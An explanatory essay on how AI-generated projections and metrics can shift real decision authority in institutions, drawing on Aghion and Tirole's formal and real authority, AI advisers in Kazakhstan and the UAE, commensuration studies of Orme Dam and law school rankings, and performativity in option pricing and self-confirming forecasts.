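# How AI Projections Can Shift Who Decides in Institutions

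## Projections, decision rights and who really decides

Governments, companies and public services increasingly ask AI systems to project how different choices would affect a number they care about. Some of these projections concern who should decide, because they estimate whether the number would be better if the system, or the people who run it, made the decision instead of whoever makes it now. Such a projection can shift control over the decision with or without a change in the rules. Most of the useful concepts for understanding this come from economists and sociologists, who studied how advice turns into control long before AI systems gave advice.

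A *metric* is a number that people use to judge how well an institution is doing, such as average waiting time or return on assets. A *projection* is a stated future value of a metric, given assumptions about what people will do. A *forecast* is a projection together with the claim that its assumptions will hold. A *counterfactual projection* gives the value the metric would have, or would have had, under a choice not taken. A *decision right* is the recognised entitlement to make a given kind of decision for an institution.

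In a hypothetical hospital group, ward managers decide which patient gets which bed, and patients wait five hours for one on average. The group buys an AI tool that analyzes admission, staffing and discharge records. The tool's report to the board projects an average wait next year of five hours if the managers keep allocating beds and 4.4 hours if the tool does it instead, a fall of 12 percent. Both figures are projections, and once the board chooses, one of them can no longer be checked. If the tool takes over, no one will see how long patients would have waited under the managers.

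The ward managers hold the right to allocate beds, and the board holds the right to decide who allocates them. The projected 12 percent cut in the average wait is presented to the board as a reason to transfer the managers' right. The board has to judge whether that cut is reason enough and whether the average wait is the right measure. But the first question is how much the board really decides when it votes on the proposal.

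### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) gave the standard account of how the right to decide, which they called *formal authority*, differs from effective control over decisions, which they called *real authority*. Different people often hold the two. Shareholders formally control a company's directors, but the directors may defer to the top executives, who in turn approve whatever the divisions propose. Aghion and Tirole took the idea from the sociologist Max Weber, who observed that officials may largely control the machinery of a bureaucracy without owning any of it.

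Their model has a superior and a subordinate. They have at least three possible projects, which all look the same until someone investigates, and each party knows that at least one would turn out very badly for him or her. A superior who knows nothing and has no recommendation therefore does nothing rather than pick at random. Her favourite project is worth B to her. The subordinate's favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far his choices suit her. She learns what the projects are worth with probability E and he learns it with probability e, and each can raise their own probability by working harder. If he finds out, he recommends the project he likes best.

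An informed superior ignores the recommendation and picks her own favourite. An uninformed one can refuse, which gets her nothing, or approve, which gets her αB on average. Since α is above zero, she approves. Her expected payoff is

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − the cost of her own investigation.

The subordinate has real authority with probability (1 − E)·e. In those cases, the superior signs off on his proposal, so he has in effect made the decision. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping. In their model, it is the superior's best option given what she knows.

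Suppose the hospital board learns enough to judge bed plans for itself one time in five, the tool has a workable plan nine times in ten, and the tool's plan is worth 80 percent as much to the board as its ideal plan. The board then decides on its own knowledge in 20 percent of cases and approves the tool's plan in 72 percent. In the other 8 percent, it approves no plan.

The model also shows how much the board will investigate. The superior investigates until the burden of a little more effort equals its benefit, which is proportional to (1 − αe)·B. This expression equals B with no adviser and 0.28·B with the hospital's tool. A good adviser therefore gives the board much less reason to investigate for itself, and a board that investigates less approves more. The subordinate's response reinforces this effect, because he works harder the less he expects his superior to overrule him.

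All this depends on the two sides wanting roughly compatible things. If the option the subordinate prefers could seriously harm the superior, she cannot safely approve it without understanding it. Aghion and Tirole point out in a footnote that formal authority is then of some use even to an uninformed superior, because she can withhold approval until the subordinate produces evidence that rules out the harmful option. But this only works with what they call hard information, which the other party can verify without effort, and not with soft information, which is only a suggestion. Even a precise projection, such as a fall of 12 percent, is soft information if the board cannot verify it.

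The rubber-stamping result holds even if a bed-allocation program has no preferences of its own, unlike the subordinate in the model, who wants perks, an easier job or a better career. The result requires an informed proposer whose best plan differs somewhat from the board's, and that difference can come from the vendor, the operations team that runs the tool, or how someone wrote its target. The part about effort applies less well, since software does not work less hard when a refusal is likely, though its developers might.

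Aghion and Tirole then ask what raises a subordinate's real authority while the superior keeps every formal right.

Overload is the most familiar reason a superior loses control. The more subordinates she has, the harder it is to spare each extra hour of attention, so she knows less about what any one of them is doing. A hospital board that receives monthly reports from separate tools for beds, operating lists, pharmacy stock and rotas is in the same position. In the model, an organisation of the best size always leaves the superior somewhat overloaded, because subordinates show more initiative when they believe she is too busy to meddle. Some loss of control is therefore worth accepting, and it does not prove that anyone has made a mistake.

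Urgency leads superiors to check less because delay does more harm. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior decides when to stop investigating and launch a product that will soon be obsolete. The shorter the product's life, the sooner she stops, and if she trusts the subordinate's choices enough, she launches without checking at all. Bed allocation is an extreme case because a bed that comes free at three in the morning has to be assigned before a committee could meet.

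Better performance measurement has the same effect, though less obviously. If the subordinate earns a bonus when the project pays off, he investigates harder and more often has something to propose. The superior keeps less of the profit and expects more of him, so she checks less. Aghion and Tirole cite General Electric in the 1980s, where head office left the long-established businesses to run on budgets and bonuses but involved itself closely in aerospace and medical equipment, where results were harder to measure. By the same reasoning, a hospital board with a reliable monthly figure for waiting times will find it easier to leave the tool unchecked.

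Having several superiors can help the subordinate too. When partners share the gains, each has less reason to investigate and hopes that another will, so usually nobody investigates much. (If investigating gets much harder the further one goes, many shallow checks can work better than one deep one, and the effect reverses.) Disagreement among the superiors can hurt the subordinate, if one of them blocks the proposal, or help, if the subordinate plays them off against each other. Finally, a superior may cultivate a reputation for stepping in only when it matters. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from rubber-stamping, because she knows that she would have chosen differently and lets the subordinate's choice stand.

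They support all of this with a model and some business history. They acknowledge that measuring real authority is the hard part, and they suggest a few ways to try: asking people, seeing whom the decisions benefit, noticing whose favor people seek, or counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates. The count has to be corrected for proposals that subordinates never make because they expect a refusal.

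### Three ways authority can move

A *rule change* could give the tool authority over the hospital's beds. The board would vote to let the tool allocate them from the first of the month. Formal authority would then have moved, with dated minutes recording the decision and a board accountable for it. A partial transfer is also possible under what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, in which the subordinate acts without asking first but the superior can still stop him afterwards. Stopping him is burdensome, so she does so only when the stakes are high.

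Authority can also move by *routine approval*. The ward managers keep their right to decide, but the tool suggests a bed and they press accept. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) gives a hypothetical example about work assignments. In one office, staff can question an AI system's recommendations and a manager decides whether to adopt them. In another, the same recommendations become default assignments, and employees must justify any departure. The software is the same, but it has much more influence in the second office. This overlaps with a rule change, because somebody had to write the requirement to justify departures. However, such a requirement tends to arrive as a software setting, and a board may never hear of it.

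Yasseri and colleagues also distinguish trusting a system from following it and from accepting its authority. Employees can distrust a system but follow it because procedure requires them to, or trust it but deny that it has the right to tell them what to do. Acceptance rates mislead because they don't measure *reliance*, the share of decisions that follow a system's advice because the system gave it. If the ward managers accept 95 percent of the suggested beds but would have picked most of those beds anyway, reliance is far below 95 percent and little authority has shifted to the system.

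The remaining possibility is *control of the options and the metric*. The board chooses freely among three plans that the tool proposes and scores by average wait, instead of asking the tool about a plan of its own. A plan that kept long-stay patients on a ward where the nurses know them is either missing from the list or scored poorly. In *Behavioural feasible set*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Park (2026) argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even though managers still give final approval.

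Park's main concern is the vendor, which the hospital board might overlook. A customer can change its prompts and workflow but cannot undo the training that fixed which recommendations the model will give. Park uses the term "stacked delegation" for an organisation delegating to a system whose limits an outside company has set. Park ran two versions of Meta's Llama model, one from before alignment training and one from after, through 20 management scenarios with two options each. Alignment training is the stage at which a developer tunes a model towards values such as safety and honesty. The later version was much less able to switch its recommendation when the context gave a legitimate reason to do so. This is good evidence that a developer can narrow the range of recommendations a model will give, but the experiment tested only models and does not show any board losing control of a decision.

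A projection can help along any of these routes, as the argument for a rule change, a reason to stop checking, or the scale used to score every option. The routes differ in how easily an outsider could detect them. A rule change leaves a document and routine approval may leave a log, but people can't overrule a plan they never saw, so there is no such decision to record.

### A board member with a vote and an adviser without one

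Two governments have brought AI systems into the room where senior people decide, and they made opposite choices about formal authority.

Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, added an AI system called SKAI to its board of directors on 26 September 2025. The system runs on a Kazakh language model, Alem LLM, and draws on board decisions going back to 2008. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025), a statement from the following week, describes SKAI as a "digital independent member" with voting rights and quotes the fund's chief executive, Nurlan Zhakupov, as saying that "technology and people are starting to make decisions together". The board list that Samruk-Kazyna later published includes SKAI as one of eight members, but the fund does not count it among the four independent directors.

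One vote in eight carries some formal authority, but not much. The prime minister chairs the board. The government is the sole shareholder, and it chooses the directors, appoints the chief executive and approves the fund's strategy.

The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), the official account of SKAI's first meeting in October 2025, is fairly specific about what SKAI contributed. SKAI reported that the fund had bought 721 billion tenge of goods from domestic producers in nine months, 75 percent more than a year earlier, and projected that purchases would far exceed the plan for the year once a locomotive order was included. This forecast did not compare alternative choices, and nobody seems to have asked how purchases would go if SKAI ran procurement. The meeting ended with an instruction to the fund's managers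 to do more for domestic producers, but there is no reason to credit SKAI with it, because the prime minister had pressed the same point at the meeting and was repeating earlier directives.

According to Samruk-Kazyna's *Annual Report 2025*, SKAI has taken part in six board meetings since its launch. None of these accounts reports a vote that SKAI cast, a disagreement with the chairman, or a director who changed position after hearing its analysis, so they do not show that SKAI changed a decision. When SKAI joined, the regional news outlet Fergana asked whether the appointment was "simply a publicity stunt", and the record since then does not settle the question. *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (Kemelova, 2026) reports that, fourteen months after SKAI's appointment, President Tokayev complained of bureaucracy and ineffective boards of directors at the fund, which has $96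 billion in assets. A new chief executive took over the same day, and the government got a month to draw up reforms. The complaint is little evidence about SKAI in particular, but it gives no reason to think that an AI director had fixed the board's problems.

In June 2025, the United Arab Emirates announced that it would give an AI system an advisory role without a vote. According to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member*, the National Artificial Intelligence System would be an advisory member of the Cabinet, the Ministerial Development Council, and the boards of all federal entities and government companies from January 2026. It was to support decision-making, analyse decisions immediately and give technical advice.

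On 2 September 2026, the Cabinet approved the launch of a Cabinet AI Adviser made up of 32 specialised assistants, as Al Amir (2026) reported in *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*. The official account, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, does not mention the system promised for January. The new adviser may be that system under another name, its successor, or something separate.

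The 32 assistants assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each subject that comes before the Cabinet, compare it with practice abroad and with national priorities, and make recommendations based on an approved set of sources. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026) adds that the system links new topics to past Cabinet decisions and finishes with a final recommendation on each. At the same meeting, the Cabinet approved a system for issuing its decisions with support from the adviser and from agentic AI, meaning AI that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. The stated reasons were continuity and speed. The Dubai Media Office account does not explain who approves what under this arrangement. That detail matters because it would show whether the Cabinet had only sped up the production of its decisions or had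 changed its rules for making them.

Officials and specialists in the country describe the adviser as an aid. The Emirati experts in Al Bayan's *خبراء إماراتيون* (2026) said that it would support ministers without replacing the human role in decisions, and one wanted clear rules on transparency, verification and accountability. The emirate of Abu Dhabi, which has its own government, uses a similar tool. Its Executive Council met in September 2026 with an AI platform that summarises every agenda item beforehand, suggests questions and recommendations during the discussion, and writes the minutes. Al Bayan's *خالد بن محمد بن زايد يترأس أول اجتماع لـ"تنفيذي أبوظبي* (2026) lists what the council decided that day, including an expansion of a nursery programme from 3,000 to 12,000 places by 2029, but does not attribute any of these decisions to the platform. The accounts of the federal adviser's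 launch do not show that it has changed a Cabinet decision, or name any decision in which it played a part.

SKAI has more formal authority than the Emirati adviser, but may well have less real authority. The Cabinet adviser covers every subject on the agenda of a body of busy ministers, and its declared purpose is to make them faster, so overload and urgency are likely to make them rely on it. It also scores the impact of each proposal and writes the recommendation, so it helps shape both the options and the metric. SKAI has a vote and, publicly at least, a procurement figure. However, this comparison is inferred from the systems' design. Ministers have departments with their own knowledge, and if they routinely ignore the adviser's recommendations, it has no real authority. Comparing recommendations with the decisions that followed would help answer the question, but neither government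 appears to have published such a comparison.

Two questions remain. The first is how a projection like the hospital's 12 percent goes from informing a decision to controlling it, and what stops that from happening. The second is whether producing such projections is a kind of power that oversight should track, even when the adviser has no vote and people still sign off on every decision, or whether it is just advice that people are right to take.

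## Putting unlike things on one metric, and who gains

The 12 percent in the hospital's report is a projected cut in the average wait. Someone first had to choose the average wait as the number to compare, which left out a bed plan's other effects on patients and nurses. Sociologists call this kind of comparison *commensuration*. *What's New with Numbers?* (Mennicken and Espeland, 2019) defines it as comparing different entities according to a common metric, a definition taken from a 1998 article by Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens.

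Some commensuration is so familiar that people stop noticing it. Prices put shoes and haircuts on one scale, and grade averages do the same for chemistry and French, turning differences of kind into differences of amount. To do this, somebody has to choose which effects to count, pick a unit for each, decide how much of one is worth how much of another, and add them up. Mennicken and Espeland point out that measurement rests on classification, because people must first agree on what they are measuring. For example, a hospital can't count readmissions until someone decides whether a patient who comes back after 31 days counts as one.

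Each of these decisions deliberately discards information, because no board could compare two plans patient by patient. But the people who make the decisions also determine which differences everyone else will see and argue about. This is why Espeland and Stevens analysed commensuration as a mode of power. In *A Quiet Exercise of Power*, the anthropologist Merry (2015) made a similar point about the indicators that international bodies use to judge countries, arguing that national and global elites, rather than local communities, usually define the categories.

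Some people respond by calling a thing incommensurable, meaning that no amount of anything else measures its worth. An economist might reply that people trade off everything in practice, including time with their children, and that refusing to put a value on something only hides the trade-off. This is partly right, because choosing between two goods means giving one up. But for some goods, refusing to put a value on them is part of having them. Someone who would sell a friendship for enough money has misunderstood friendship. The philosopher Joseph Raz called such goods constitutive incommensurables, and Espeland used his idea to explain a fight over a dam.

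### Orme Dam

For more than forty years, the US Bureau of Reclamation planned to build Orme Dam where the Salt and Verde rivers meet in central Arizona. The dam would have flooded most of the Fort McDowell reservation, where a few hundred Yavapai people lived on a fragment of their ancestral land. Espeland's *Legally Mediated Identity* (1994) draws on a year she spent as a social analyst on the Bureau's study of the dam. Her later book, *The Struggle for Water* (1998), follows three groups: older engineers committed to the dam, younger Bureau staff committed to "rational choice" decision-making, and the Yavapai.

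Engineers had dominated the Bureau since 1902, and its documents on the dam never mentioned the Yavapai during the first thirty years of planning. Then the National Environmental Policy Act, which became law in 1970, required federal agencies to compare the environmental and social effects of a project with those of its alternatives, including doing nothing. The Bureau's first document to cover the Yavapai, in 1976, did so badly. Its consultants reasoned that the tribe would probably survive this forced removal because it had survived earlier ones. The Bureau later withdrew the document, and in 1978 it began the largest study in its history.

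Planners, sociologists, biologists and decision experts ran the new study, in an agency that resented the law that had brought them in. They had respectable reasons for wanting a common scale. The Bureau had often left out whatever was hard to quantify or bad for dam-building. The new staff wanted to include it, give the public's preferences a formal place, and produce a decision that would stand up in court. They put prices on the economic effects, turned public preferences into scores, and combined the social effects in a "Social Well Being Account". To get one social figure for each plan, they had to rate and weight the forced removal of the Yavapai, the removal of some non-Indian residents and the reduction in flooding on a single scale.

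The Yavapai would not name a price for their land. "The land is our mother", a teenager told Espeland. "You don't sell your mother." Some officials and politicians took this for a bargaining tactic, but the Yavapai still refused to sell after a tentative offer of $33 million.

The objection went beyond money. The Bureau's method scored each plan by the changes it would cause, so whatever was the same under every plan, including the tribe's history, could not affect the result. In 1875, the government had marched about 1,400 people, most of them Yavapai, some 200 miles through winter mountains, and many died. The order that created the reservation promised that no one would force the Yavapai off their land again. Only the dam would have broken that promise, but the method counted later effects and had no entry for the wrong of breaking a promise. It also did not formally represent who would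 bear the costs and who would enjoy the benefits. The history did count indirectly, because the analysts cited it to justify a large weight on the land's significance.

Most of the Yavapai cooperated with the study because a boycott seemed too risky, but they put their effort elsewhere. In September 1981, nearly a hundred of them, about a quarter of the community, walked 32 miles to the state capitol in extreme heat. That year, Interior Secretary James Watt rejected Orme Dam in favor of a plan to raise one existing dam, replace another and build a new one at a different site.

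The older engineers lost the dam they had wanted and much of their freedom to ignore its effects. The younger staff made more lasting gains, because their methods kept spreading inside and outside the Bureau. The new law gave the Yavapai a formal standing they had never had, but within the study their own knowledge of what the land meant counted for less than the judgement of credentialed experts. They won political standing by bypassing the study. Espeland set out to explain the cultural conflict rather than the decision, so her account cannot show how much the march and the analysis each contributed to the outcome. She does say that the Bureau would surely have built the dam if the law had not forced it to prepare an acceptable alternative.

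### A magazine's formula for law schools

The Bureau used its scale for one decision. A yearly ranking better shows how a metric affects an organisation, because people have time to adapt to it. The American magazine *U.S. News & World Report* has ranked law schools annually since 1990. In the mid-2000s, its formula gave 40 percent of the weight to reputation among academics and practitioners, 25 percent to selectivity, 20 percent to graduates' jobs and bar results, and 15 percent to faculty resources.

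For *Fear of Falling*, Sauder and Espeland (2007) conducted 140 long interviews about the effects of these rankings, 37 of them with current or former deans. They also visited seven schools, analysed application statistics and interviewed 30 business school administrators for comparison. Their central concept is *reactivity*, which means that people change what they do because someone is measuring them. In *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification*, Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder (2021) look back on two mechanisms the research identified.

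A ranking can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, a case of performativity. Applicants prefer higher-ranked schools, so a school that drops attracts weaker applicants, whose test scores then count against it in the next ranking. Application statistics support the first half of this loop, because a school's rank affected how many people applied, how many of the strongest students applied, and how many of those admitted enrolled.

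The other mechanism is commensuration. The magazine applied one formula to every school, including those that existed to train public-service lawyers or to admit people whom the profession had long kept out. Schools got no credit for these missions and could lose points by pursuing them well.

Schools moved money towards whatever the formula counted. One dean found that a promotional magazine cost more than $100,000 a year and required one full-time employee, although many recipients of such mailings threw them away unread. Admissions deans said that scholarships for high test scores had almost entirely replaced scholarships for students in need. Some schools improved their numbers without improving anything else, by moving students with low scores into part-time programmes that the formula left out, or by pressing professors to take leave in spring because the magazine counted teachers in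 the autumn. The University of Texas fell from 18th to 29th in 1998 after 61 graduates failed to return a job survey, because the magazine assumed that three quarters of those who did not reply were unemployed.

Sauder and Espeland also found changes in who answered to whom. Deans had to explain small movements in rank to students, alumni, trustees and newspapers. In a meeting about something else, one university president demanded that a dean produce a plan within six months for getting the school into the second tier. Candidates for deanships had to arrive with a strategy for the rankings.

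Admissions staff formally kept their role but lost much of their discretion. One dean admitted an applicant he thought immature and probably lazy because he "couldn't pass on that score". At another school, a scholarship programme aimed at raising test scores drove out the dean of admissions, who did not believe in admitting on numbers alone. The school then tied part of the successor's pay to the numbers. In career offices, people who had taken the job to advise students spent their time tracing graduates instead. One director and her staff of four spent most of six weeks a year on this and considered hiring private detectives.

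In Aghion and Tirole's terms, real authority moved without any change in formal authority. No school gave the magazine a vote on admissions, and the magazine had no interest in who got in. Applicants with high scores gained leverage too, because they could ask a school to match a better-ranked rival's offer. Espeland calls this a "weird reversal of power", since applicants had been among the least powerful people involved.

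The interviews have limits as evidence. The researchers did not sample randomly, several of the stories about cheating concern other people's schools, and administrators have an obvious reason to resent a ranking that makes them accountable. The comparison with business schools makes the findings more convincing. Several publications ranked business schools, often with different results, and their deans reported that a small drop mattered less and that they kept more control over their reputations. If administrators were only complaining about scrutiny, more rankings should have led to stronger complaints.

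Dental schools organised a successful boycott, but the law schools that refused to take part early on failed because the magazine estimated their missing figures, almost always low. *The logic of quantification* (Chun and Sauder, 2022) drew on fourteen months of observation and 100 interviews in Korean higher education. It found that numerical thinking had reshaped universities' structure, practices, power and culture, and that these changes made that thinking harder to remove.

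### Why outsiders may want the metric

Much of this evidence comes from people who lost discretion, but outsiders often have good reason to want insiders to have less of it. In *Trust in Numbers*, first published in 1995, the historian Porter (2020) questions the usual view that numbers owe their prestige to their success in natural science. In *The Greatest Number*, a conversation with Florin, he says that experts left to themselves prefer to judge flexibly and make exceptions, and that they submit to rigid calculation when sceptical outsiders stop taking their word. On this account, a profession that insists on strict numerical rules is often too weak to get its own judgement accepted.

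Surfing Complexity's *Book review trust in numbers* (2024) quotes nineteenth-century British actuaries, one of Porter's examples. When the state considered imposing uniform methods on life insurers, the actuaries protested that a sound company depended on "judgment and discretion" and that uniform rules might produce "uniform errors". One feared that the post of government actuary would go to a brilliant mathematician with no experience of the business. These are serious arguments, and law school deans made very similar ones. But an insider trying to avoid inspection would say the same things, and someone outside the profession can't easily tell the difference.

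Porter argues that rule-bound calculation "enforces a kind of equality" because nobody gets special treatment. If a few welfare officials awarded benefits according to their own sense of need, he suggests, they might favour people close to them, even without meaning any harm, and the people they saw as different would do worst. He would still let professional discretion temper the rules.

Both American cases give Porter some support. When engineers at the Bureau decided for themselves what was relevant, they left the Yavapai out of the record for thirty years. A crude weight in a social account was better than that. At the law schools, one dean who liked the rankings said it had become "harder to pull the wool over people's eyes", and some who disliked them conceded they should have been asking all along where their graduates found work. Less than 5 percent of the administrators interviewed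 thought well of the rankings, even though Sauder and Espeland went looking for those who did. But the rankings hold administrators to account, so the administrators' near-unanimity is weak evidence that students were worse off.

A common metric can therefore shift authority from insiders to two groups. Outsiders gain grounds to object, and the people who write the formula gain control over which objections can be supported with a number. A law student could confront the dean with a fall in rank, but had no similar evidence of poor teaching, because the formula did not measure teaching quality. Porter's defence is strongest where outsiders can challenge the formula as well as use it. Applicants could use the magazine's ranking, but only the magazine could change the weights.

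### How the weights pick the plan

Suppose the hospital board is choosing between two bed plans. The quick plan puts each patient in the first free bed anywhere. The home-ward plan holds some beds back so that patients stay with nurses who know them. The board cares about the average wait, now 5 hours, and about readmissions within 30 days, now 10 in 100 patients. Each plan's score is the weighted average of the percentage by which it cuts the wait and the percentage by which it cuts readmissions.

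| | Quick plan | Home-ward plan |
|---|---|---|
| Projected average wait | 4.4 hours (12% cut) | 4.8 hours (4% cut) |
| Projected readmissions | 10 in 100 (no change) | 8.8 in 100 (12% cut) |
| Score with 70% of the weight on waiting | 8.4 | 6.4 |
| Score with 50% of the weight on waiting | 6.0 | 8.0 |

If *w* is the share of the weight given to waiting, the quick plan scores 12*w* and the home-ward plan scores 4*w* + 12(1 − *w*). They tie at *w* = 0.6, and the quick plan wins if *w* is higher. The choice therefore depends on *w* even if all four projections are exactly right.

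Even with equal weights, the ranking depends on the units. If an analyst records readmissions in percentage points instead, the same improvement, from 10 percent to 8.8 percent, enters the sum as 1.2 rather than 12. The quick plan still scores 6.0, but the home-ward plan drops to 2.6, so the winner changes even though the weights and projections stay the same.

Published weights can mislead for other reasons too. Median scores on the law school admission test made up only 12.5 percent of the magazine's formula, but one analysis that Sauder and Espeland cite found that they could explain 90 percent of the differences in rank. Schools with high scores probably also had strong reputations, so the scores may not have caused all of those differences on their own. Even so, a dean who read only the stated weights would have badly misjudged what separated one school from another.

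Whoever sets the weights and units therefore makes part of the decision before anyone projects anything, though only part, because a plan that does worse on both measures loses whatever the weights. If the board sets the weights itself, it makes that part of the decision early and in the open. If it receives only the final scores, it may unknowingly approve someone else's view of how much extra waiting is acceptable to prevent one readmission. An effect left out of the formula, such as the strain on nurses, has a weight of zero.

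This arithmetic is the same whether a person or an AI system proposes the weights. The organisational findings are less certain to apply to AI, because the dam and law school studies examined measures that people designed. It is still reasonable to infer that an AI system that proposed its own metric could shift authority in similar ways. A tool that assesses several kinds of impact and then makes one recommendation, as the Emirati Cabinet's adviser does, has to weigh them against each other, even if nobody has written the weights down.

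But the magazine published its formula and applied it to everyone, so deans could study it, criticize it in public and plan around it. An AI tool might suggest a different metric for each question, which would make it harder for staff to tailor their work to the metric and for outsiders to object to it. The business school comparison suggests that several tools with different weights would each have less influence than one tool that everybody used, though none of the studies described here tested this with AI advisers. An AI tool could also make the weighting easier to see than the magazine or the Bureau did. It could quickly recalculate the hospital's scores under every possible weight, show that the answer changes at 60 percent, and leave the board to decide whether the weight should be above or below that.

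## Projections that change what they project

When the hospital board compared two bed plans, it assumed that its four projections would come out the same whatever anyone did with them. That assumption holds for eclipses but often fails for waiting times, because the people whose work affects the waits can read the projection and react to it. If managers hear that waits on one ward will rise, they may send it more nurses, which keeps the waits from rising. Social scientists call this *performativity*, the capacity of a model, measure or prediction to change the thing it describes. The law school rankings had this effect. Projections raise an extra difficulty because people usually judge them by whether they came true.

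### From "I do" to option prices

The word comes from the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin. As MacKenzie and Bamford recount in *Counterperformativity*, he pointed out in a 1956 BBC radio talk that some meaningful sentences are neither true nor false. "When I say 'I do'", he said, "I am not reporting on a marriage, I am indulging in it". The words only work under the right conditions. For example, both partners must be free to marry, and an authorised person must conduct the ceremony.

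The French sociologist Michel Callon later applied the idea to economics, arguing that a mathematical model can also do things once bankers and regulators use it. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at Edinburgh, took this up in a study of options. An option is a contract that lets its holder buy or sell an asset at a set price up to a set date. *An Engine, Not a Camera* (MacKenzie, 2006) describes how Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton published a theory of what options should cost in 1973, the year the first modern options exchange opened in Chicago.

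MacKenzie distinguished several claims that people tend to confuse. The definitions below follow his wording as Mäki (2013) quotes it in *Performativity*. "Barnesian" refers to the sociologist Barry Barnes.

| Type | Meaning | Example from options |
|---|---|---|
| Generic performativity | People in the economy use some piece of economics | Traders price options with the Black-Scholes-Merton formula |
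| Effective performativity | Using it has some effect on the economy | Trade in options grows because the theory makes it respectable |
| Barnesian performativity | Using it makes the economy more like the theory | Option prices move towards the formula's values |
| Counterperformativity | Using it makes the economy less like the theory | Trading based on the theory worsens a crash that the theory makes almost impossible |

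The Barnesian claim has a plausible mechanism. A trader who believes the formula buys options that cost less than it implies and sells those that cost more. Enough of these trades will pull prices towards the formula's values. MacKenzie and Yuval Millo concluded in *Constructing a market, performing theory* (2003) that the theory succeeded because traders used it in this way and because markets changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate, not because it had discovered an existing pattern in prices. Economics had also helped derivatives exchanges recover the legitimacy they lost in the first half of the twentieth century.

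On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones industrial average fell 22.6 percent. Athenarium's *Derivatives, marijuana and thalidomide*, which summarises MacKenzie and Millo's history, explains that option prices then stopped fitting the original model because investors had come to expect crashes and priced options accordingly. MacKenzie and Bamford use the term "counterperformativity" only for cases where using a model undermines its own assumptions, not for every case where a model fails to fit. Portfolio insurance, a technique derived from option theory, may be an example. Investors who use it sell as prices fall, and if many sell at once, they deepen the fall.

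### Did the model cause the change?

It is much easier to show that people used a theory than to show that using it changed anything. Healy (2006), in *MacKenzie's Engine*, points out that markets consist of people acting together, so people necessarily perform them in one sense that is not very interesting. MacKenzie rejects the opposite extreme, what he calls the "crude claim" that any formula would have come true if sufficiently authoritative people had proposed it. A trader could indeed have made money by betting against a badly wrong formula. But if a formula has to be roughly right to catch on, some of its later accuracy comes from having been right already, and a historian has to separate that from whatever its users caused.

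It is hard to show that the Black-Scholes formula changed option prices. If prices did move closer to the formula's values between 1973 and 1987, traders who used it could have caused the shift, but so could cheaper trading and stronger competition, even if nobody had consulted the formula. MacKenzie and Millo's explanation includes changes in the market itself, which count as performativity only where the theory helped cause them. A comparison with a similar market whose traders lacked the formula would help settle the question.

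Haug and Taleb (2011), in *Option traders use (very) sophisticated heuristics, never the Black-Scholes-Merton formula*, deny even the generic claim. They argue that traders use a rule of thumb and keep adjusting its measure of volatility, which contradicts the model it is named after. If so, prices may fit the formula closely only because the formula resembled what traders already did.

Brisset (2017), in *On Performativity*, argues that the option-pricing model never became self-fulfilling, and he takes the 1987 crash as proof that the financial world never matched the theory behind the model. The crash is good evidence against the theory's picture of share prices, but weaker evidence about option prices before the crash, which could have followed the formula because traders still trusted it. *Questioning the performativity thesis* (2009) examined another disputed case, the US Federal Communications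 Commission's auctions, which economists helped to design. It found that the auctions did not make auction theory true in any meaningful way and were not a convincing example of weaker performativity either.

Mäki objects to using the word "performativity" when a published formula changes prices. Saying "I promise" is making a promise, but publishing a formula changes a price only if people learn the formula, come to trust it and trade on it. Mäki leaves the empirical evidence aside, but his distinction also applies to AI projections. The claim that a projection brought about its own outcome is an ordinary causal claim, so it needs evidence about what would have happened if someone had published a different number.

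### One accurate projection, or two

Economists worried about published forecasts long before Callon. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the mathematics back to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that an accurate public forecast is still possible in principle. If R(p) is the outcome that follows when someone publishes the projection p, with both on a scale from 0 to 1, then the projection is accurate when R(p) = p. If R has no jumps, its graph must meet the diagonal somewhere, so at least one accurate projection exists.

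Suppose the hospital group opens a clinic and publishes a projection of the share of invited patients who will use it. Patients are more willing to go to a clinic that they expect to be popular, so actual use is 0.3 plus half the projection. If the group publishes 0.4, use is 0.5. If it publishes 0.8, use is 0.7. To find the accurate projection, solve

p = 0.3 + 0.5p, so 0.5p = 0.3 and p = 0.6.

Only a projection of 0.6 matches the result it produces. An analyst who starts at 0.3 and each year publishes the previous year's result will publish 0.45, then 0.525, then 0.5625, halving the remaining gap to 0.6 each time. The projection influences patients, but an analyst who wants to be accurate has no choice about what to publish.

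Now suppose that managers react too. They staff the clinic fully if the projection is at least 0.5 and cut its hours if it is lower. Use is 0.8 with full staffing and 0.2 with short hours, so projections of 0.8 and 0.2 are both accurate and any other is wrong. Each is a *self-confirming projection*, one that comes true because people act on it after it is published, although a different projection might have come true instead. Whoever chooses which one to publish also chooses whether the clinic thrives. The managers keep the right to set the clinic's hours, but the analyst has real authority over that decision. The analyst may not know this. An analyst who publishes a first guess of 0.49 and then revises it to match the data will settle at 0.2, while one who starts at 0.5 will settle at 0.8.

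(If patients avoided a clinic that they expected to be crowded, so that use was 0.8 after a low projection and 0.2 after a high one, no published number would be accurate. Traffic predictions can work like this, because drivers switch to a road that they hear is empty.)

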